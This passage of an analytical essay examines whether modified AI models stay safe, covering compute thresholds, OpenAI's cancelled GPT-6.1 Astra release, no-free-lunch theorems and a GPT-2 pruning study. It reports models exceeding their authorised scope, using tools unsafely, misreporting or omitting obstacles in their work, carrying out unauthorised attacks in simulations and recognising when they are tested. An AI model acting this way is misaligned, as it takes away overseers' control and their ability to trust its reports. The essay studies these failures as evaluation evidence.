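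The compute threshold is simple to apply, but it has all the weaknesses of using compute to measure how far a modified model is from the tested one. The fine-tuning run described earlier would use about 67,000 times less compute than the threshold. The threshold is meant for deciding who is responsible for a model, so being below it is not evidence that a change is safe.

AI developers have used thresholds of their own. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, called for a full assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The second condition deals directly with drift, which Anthropic measured in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate how much the improvements mattered.

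OpenAI relies more on tests at fixed points. An OpenAI safety overview describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use. The company also retests its models against known jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals. A worrying result can lead to more tests. In August 2026, after internal evaluations of a model called Astra, the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI then expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

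Even an update receives considerable testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks, health advice, deception, obedience to restrictions and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning, and includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Ten weeks later, OpenAI published another long report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for an update with the same major version number.

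### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Between those two releases, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 and confirmed on 28 September that it would not, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users.

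The previous version had done very well on a test of the first of these. OpenAI had built the test to check whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. An engineer might have expected the next version to behave much the same way.

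GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at finishing long tasks without help and was less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult. But it sometimes continued without asking for permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. It was also less honest about what it had and had not done. Jain told the Wall Street Journal, whose report Mint carried, that OpenAI has to balance persistence against staying within scope. A rule that accepted updates because they completed more tasks would probably have accepted this one.

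This is good evidence for testing, because OpenAI found the problem before the public could use the model and didn't need a theory of why persistence and overstepping go together. But Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the original report did not name the two evaluations that had got worse. The published accounts also leave out the scores, the pass marks and what OpenAI had changed in the model's training data, method or size. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a small change had a large effect or whether GPT-6.1 was a very different model with a similar name.

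The earlier result of zero also depended on the test. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in the institute's simulations. The two evaluations used different tasks, so both results can be right. But a successor that matched GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's test might still have carried out unauthorised attacks in the institute's simulations.

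In a trust-region search, rejecting a step means going back to the previous design. OpenAI may not have done that with GPT-6.1 Astra. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that the company could use the model's base for further training, so later models might start from the design that failed.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it confirmed the cancellation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card as reporting that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had failed. Without GPT-6.1's scores, readers can't tell how much OpenAI corrected the problem and how much it accepted a small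 decline. The card also reports more signs that the new model recognised when it was being tested, so similar scores may be weaker evidence than before.

### What would developers give up?

A search that only takes small steps may settle on a design that is better than its neighbors and miss a better one further away. SafeOpt also can't reach a good design surrounded by unsafe ones. The missed improvement could be large. Zhong and colleagues roughly doubled an AI agent's gains by asking it for unconventional ideas. But their agent was free to make any change, and they did not test how much of the extra gain it could have reached in small steps.

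A rule that keeps modifications close to tested designs could still allow large changes. A developer could try a new architecture if it then tested the result as a new design, without counting earlier tests. Large changes would therefore need more testing than small ones. This works only if the tests are safe to run.

The more immediate drawback is delay. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause after the Hugging Face incident and extra safety work had delayed GPT-6 Astra by "a certain number of weeks". Competitors may not wait. In August, OpenAI said it was pausing some of its work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two companies on different release schedules while both were preparing to sell shares to the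 public.

Developers have nevertheless accepted some restraint. By the end of September the heads of both companies had called for slower development, and OpenAI had given up a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed its tests. It is less clear whether developers would accept a trust region, which would limit the size of each change and so restrict what they could train. By November the companies were competing hard again. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI promoted GPT-6.2 Astra as better than Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut.

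Outsiders would also find such a limit hard to enforce. They can test a released model, but they can't see how far its training moved it from the previous one unless the developer gives them access to both versions.

Drug and device makers have a reason to accept an approved envelope, because without one they would need permission for many more of their changes. Most AI developers can already change their models without permission, so the same envelope would be a new restriction for them.

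## What can theory supply that more testing cannot?

Keeping a change small helps only if similar designs behave alike, and engineers can't establish that from test results alone. Suppose a system has three on/off options, which gives eight designs, and engineers test six and find them all safe. Each of the other two could still be safe or unsafe, which leaves four possibilities. All four fit the results, so the engineers can't choose between them without assuming something about how untested designs relate to tested ones.

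### The no-free-lunch theorems

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use the same arithmetic to explain results that Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s. Whatever an engineer predicts for the two untested designs, she will be right about both in one of the four cases, right about only one in two of the cases, and wrong about both in the last. If the four cases are equally likely, she will be wrong half the time on average. The theorems extend this to any number of designs. All methods of prediction do equally well on untested designs when averaged evenly over every possible relation between design and outcome.

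Engineers often choose a surrogate model by *cross-validation*, which means setting aside some results and picking the model that predicts them best. Wolpert concluded that this has no more formal justification than picking the model that predicts them worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) adds that scientists who favour cross-validation must in effect favour some relations over others.

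If all relations were equally likely, each untested outcome would be a coin toss unrelated to the test results. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue, with good reason, that giving every relation equal weight therefore assumes from the start that nobody can learn anything, and that Wolpert never justified doing so. They accept the weaker conclusion that any method using only data does badly in some situation where another method does well.

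Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give evidence that the real world is unlike the one in the theorems. They measure the complexity of a set of results by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces it. For a record of 1,000 coin tosses, the chance that a program at least 21 bits shorter than the record could reproduce it is at most about one in a million. Yet trained networks compressed the correct answers in most of the datasets they tried, which rules out, with very high confidence, that those answers were random. They also found that language models favour simple sequences even before training.

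The theorems are therefore a poor objection to maps in general, but safety requires more than success on typical cases. If a system has 20 on/off options, "every design is safe" is a simple rule. "Every design is safe unless all 20 options are on" is nearly as simple, and the two rules differ on only one of the 1,048,576 designs. Specifying any other single design as the exception would add only about 20 bits to the rule. A preference for simple rules thus gives only weak grounds for ruling out a rare failure.

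### Is an assumption already a theory?

Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods need both data and a set of candidate relations chosen by the user. Any guarantee holds only relative to that set. Similarly, the grid calculation and SafeOpt require the engineer to supply L, the limit on how fast outcomes change.

Tests can show that L is too small but never that it is large enough. *Sparsity*, the assumption that interactions involve only a few parameters, is easier to check because engineers can try to predict the results of larger combinations from smaller ones. In a study by He and colleagues, results for pairs of rules predicted one outcome of combining all three rules to within about a percentage point, but predictions for another outcome were less accurate. Success with three rules wouldn't establish that the method works with ten.

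A *symmetry* assumption is that certain different designs must behave alike, and mathematics can sometimes prove it. For example, reordering a hidden layer's units doesn't change a network's answers, so one test covers all of the about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders of a 1,000-unit layer. Most assumptions about AI systems are far less secure.

A limit on how fast outcomes change is hardly a theory in the ordinary sense, since it doesn't explain why the limit holds. But it applies to designs that nobody has tested, so engineers have to justify it. If they cite earlier tests, they are assuming that the pattern in those tests continues, and that assumption needs justification too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss this regress and don't think philosophers have settled it.

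A theory of the mechanism also rests on observations, so it doesn't end the regress, but it can bring in evidence from outside the map. Durand shortened his list of propeller variables by using the principle that physical laws don't depend on the units people use. Evidence from all of physics supports that principle, and no number of extra propeller tests would have provided that support.

### The case for reliability without explanation

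The philosopher Joseph Pitt thinks this respect for theory is misplaced. In *What Engineers Know* (2001), he judges knowledge by whether people can act on it successfully. Scientific claims depend on theories, which scientists keep replacing, but a reference book of stress calculations still works. Pitt therefore considers engineering knowledge more secure than scientific knowledge.

Pitt adds the condition that the user of such a book must "factor in the appropriate contingencies". For dams and beams, long experience has taught engineers what these are. The engineers who fitted cowlings to the Fokker had good data but didn't know that the engine's position relative to the wing was one of the contingencies. He also says that engineers can tell when they have succeeded because they know what the job is. That is true of a bridge that must carry a certain load, but nobody has a complete list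 of what an AI system must not do.

Medicine is a stronger example for his side. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped early because those people developed more cancer and died more often than the control group.

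A careful trial can therefore be better evidence than a plausible explanation. But a trial of one drug isn't enough to approve a chemically similar one, and a company that changes the active molecule normally has to run new trials. The example of medicine supports testing each new version more than predicting its effects from a map of old ones.

How much harm a mistake would do also matters. Materials scientists can reasonably use an unexplained program to outline objects in microscope images, because a few wrong pixels do little harm and the program saves hours of work. Even when mistakes are serious, an unexplained system may be the best one available. Neither argument shows that an unexplained system will still perform well after it is modified.

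Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed a general version of the case, which they call *computational reliabilism*. They argue that people should trust the results of a computer simulation if the process that produced them is reliable, even if nobody can follow every step. They name four sources of evidence for reliability:

- verification and validation, or checking that the program does its calculations correctly and that its results match the world
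- robustness analysis, or checking whether the results survive changes in the assumptions
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge

*Beyond transparency* applies the same idea to algorithms in general and looks for justification outside the algorithm rather than in an account of how it works.

This standard is more demanding than a high test score, but it still depends on theory, because experts use theory to decide which results are plausible and which assumptions to vary. A system's history is also weaker evidence after someone modifies it, as Littlewood and Strigini argued about software.

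*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) responds to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who argued that a few extreme errors should lower our assessment of an algorithm however seldom they occur. A reliabilist could treat such errors as a separate outcome, with its own limit on how often they may occur. But confirming a very low limit takes millions of trials, and the next version would need its own trials unless there were reason to expect the earlier results to carry over.

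Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the general approach but think it leaves too much out. They argue that assessing reliability requires considering the people who use the system and the ethical stakes. When results guide action, those people also need their own reasons to rely on those results, which usually requires institutions that divide up the work of checking.

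### Two wings at supersonic speed

Engineers also test theories to find out whether designers can rely on them. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) describes an example from Vincenti's work in the late 1940s, when he ran a supersonic wind tunnel for NACA in California.

Allen Puckett, at the California Institute of Technology, had calculated the drag in frictionless air of triangular wings that were thickest along a ridge. He predicted that moving the ridge well forward would greatly reduce the drag at 1.53 times the speed of sound. Vincenti's team tested one wing with the ridge halfway back and another with it a fifth of the way back. The second wing had more drag than the first, contrary to Puckett's prediction.

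The team suspected friction. Air close to a wing flows smoothly at first and then becomes turbulent, and turbulent air causes much more friction. The engineers couldn't predict where this change would happen, so they adapted a British method for detecting it. They coated each wing with a liquid that was mostly glycerin and ran the tunnel for up to 20 minutes. The liquid dried faster under turbulent air, so when they dusted the wing with talcum powder, the powder stuck only where the flow had been smooth. Smooth flow covered about three quarters of the wing with the ridge halfway back and only a quarter of the other wing.

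This also fitted what engineers knew from slower flight, where airflow tends to stay smooth if the pressure falls along the wing and to become turbulent if the pressure rises. Moving the ridge forward reduced pressure drag but enlarged the area of rising pressure, which increased friction drag.

Testing corrected a mistaken ranking here. The engineers didn't need an explanation to see that the second wing had more drag, but the explanation helps with wings and conditions they didn't test. If the air were turbulent over all of both wings, the friction should be about the same on each, and the wing with the forward ridge could have less drag after all. A designer who knows this has a reason to check the flow before relying on the ranking for a larger wing or a rougher surface. Separating two kinds of drag had helped Theodorsen with the cowling in a similar way.

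### Can anyone explain deep learning?

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) argues that a theory of this kind is emerging for neural networks. Mathematicians can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly, and other networks become simpler as their width approaches infinity. The paper also points to scaling laws, theory-derived rules for setting hyperparameters (such as muP), and patterns that recur in very different networks. It proposes the name *learning mechanics* for this theory.

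Simon and colleagues think the main obstacle is complexity, since very little about training is hidden. Researchers know the exact rule that changes the weights, and they can record every weight and activation. The engineers at Langley had less access to what they were studying. Even so, Simon and colleagues accept that developers still rely on methods found mainly by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in their daily work.

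The theory they describe would predict broad averages, and it would put accurate predictions of typical behaviour ahead of worst-case guarantees. It would therefore leave much the same gap as a scaling law, which can predict average loss but not a rare harmful answer. But they also want the theory to define where it stops applying. They expect it to fail for many small, handcrafted or unusual networks, and an AI designer that edits single weights or writes its own components might produce such a network.

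*Mechanistic interpretability* works at a finer scale, studying what particular parts of a trained network do. Simon and colleagues compare it to biology and their own programme to physics, and expect the two approaches to help each other.

The blog post *black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024) calls explanations "almost always nonsense" and recommends testing whether an algorithm does meaningful harm to the people it affects. It concedes that such tests offer little help in repairing a system, but says that repairs are an engineer's job, not an auditor's. Although that is a fair defence of auditing, someone who wants to modify a system safely is in the engineer's position.

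### Thirty per cent of the neurons

In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) studied *pruning*, which removes parts of a finished network to make it smaller. They used GPT-2, an old language model with 117 million weights, because researchers had already worked out how it does one small task. The task is to finish a sentence that names two people and then has one of them give something to the other. If the sentence mentions Mary and John and breaks off as John is handing someone a drink, the right next word is "Mary". GPT-2 does this mainly with a *circuit* of 26 attention heads, the units that move information between words. Some of these heads copy the right name to the output.

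Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30, 50 or 70 per cent of either the attention heads or the neurons in the layers between them. They chose what to remove by the size of its weights or at random. On the name task, they counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50 per cent:

| Parts removed | Perplexity | Accuracy on the name task |
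|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 94.8% |
| 30% of heads, by size | 23.4 | 51.4% |
| 30% of neurons, by size | 74.6 | 17.7% |
| 30% of neurons, at random | 102.1 | 35.6% |
| 30% of heads, at random | 140.1 | 36.4% |
| 70% of neurons, by size | 18,934 | 42.2% |

Measured by perplexity, removing 30 per cent of the neurons by size did less damage than removing 30 per cent of the heads at random. But that neuron-pruned version did the worst of all twelve on the name task, where it systematically chose the wrong name. On average, the original model gave the right name about 19 times the probability of the wrong one, while the pruned version gave the wrong name about 12 times the probability of the right one.

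All 26 heads were still there. The copying heads still copied a name, but they now attended mostly to the wrong one. Faumi and Sumanathilaka think the missing neurons had supplied information the heads used to find the right name. This explanation is doubtful because it requires that they removed the neurons with the largest weights, and they write in their methods section that they removed those with the smallest.

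They conclude that tests of outputs can miss damage to a circuit. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, since accuracy on the name task is itself a test of outputs. An engineer who ran that test would have found the fault without knowing the circuit existed. Perplexity had also risen to more than six times its original value, so a careful engineer would probably have rejected the model for that alone. Ranking by perplexity put two badly damaged models in the wrong order, which is a reason to measure more outcomes.

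Knowledge of the mechanism would help more if two models had the same score for different reasons. Removing 70 per cent of the heads by size and removing 70 per cent of the neurons at random both left accuracy on the name task at 47.9 per cent. The first model had lost its copying heads, while the second still had them but they no longer received useful information. The two models might respond differently to further training, and nobody could tell this from the score alone. But Faumi and Sumanathilaka didn't train any model after pruning it, so we don't know whether the difference matters.

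The name circuit was also a poor guide to how the model handled another task, completing a year so that it came later than an earlier one. Performance on this task depended more on the neurons than on the heads. Removing 30 per cent of the neurons by size reduced accuracy from 94.0 to 0.2 per cent, while removing 30 per cent of the heads by size left it at 66.1 per cent.

The study covers two artificial tasks, with one random seed and one small model that had no safety training. Larger models may have more spare capacity, and retraining might repair the damage. Faumi and Sumanathilaka offer their findings as hypotheses to test on other circuits.

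### How much theory is enough?

Vincenti's team never worked out a formula for where the air would turn turbulent, but they knew that the position mattered and could measure it. Without a complete theory of flow, they could still check whether a new test was in the same regime as an old one. To use a map beyond the tested region, engineers need at least a reason to think that a certain quantity controls the outcome and a way to measure that quantity before anything goes wrong.

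A theory that provides such a quantity for one purpose may not provide it for another. In Lingle's table, the best learning rate times the width is 2 at every width, much as the theory behind muP would suggest. If this product also marked the edge of stable training, engineers could find the edge on a small network and avoid it on a large one. The table includes a run with a product of 32 at each width:

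| Width | Best loss | Loss when rate × width = 32 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.706 | 4.030 | 0.324 |
| 512 | 2.967 | 3.383 | 0.416 |
| 2048 | 2.738 | 7.247 | 4.509 |

The two smaller networks got moderately worse, and the largest failed. These are single runs, but they suggest that a theory can be good enough to find the best setting but not the dangerous ones.

Partial theories also need testing where they make their boldest predictions. Puckett's calculation was correct about pressure but wrong about which wing had less drag. Miller and colleagues' prediction about noise in images was more successful, which gives engineers some reason to trust the theory about where the line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on shifted data will hold.

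Even partial theories are weak for the behaviour that matters most to safety. Zhang and colleagues predicted the damage from fine-tuning well enough to suggest which questions to test first, but not well enough to justify leaving the others out.
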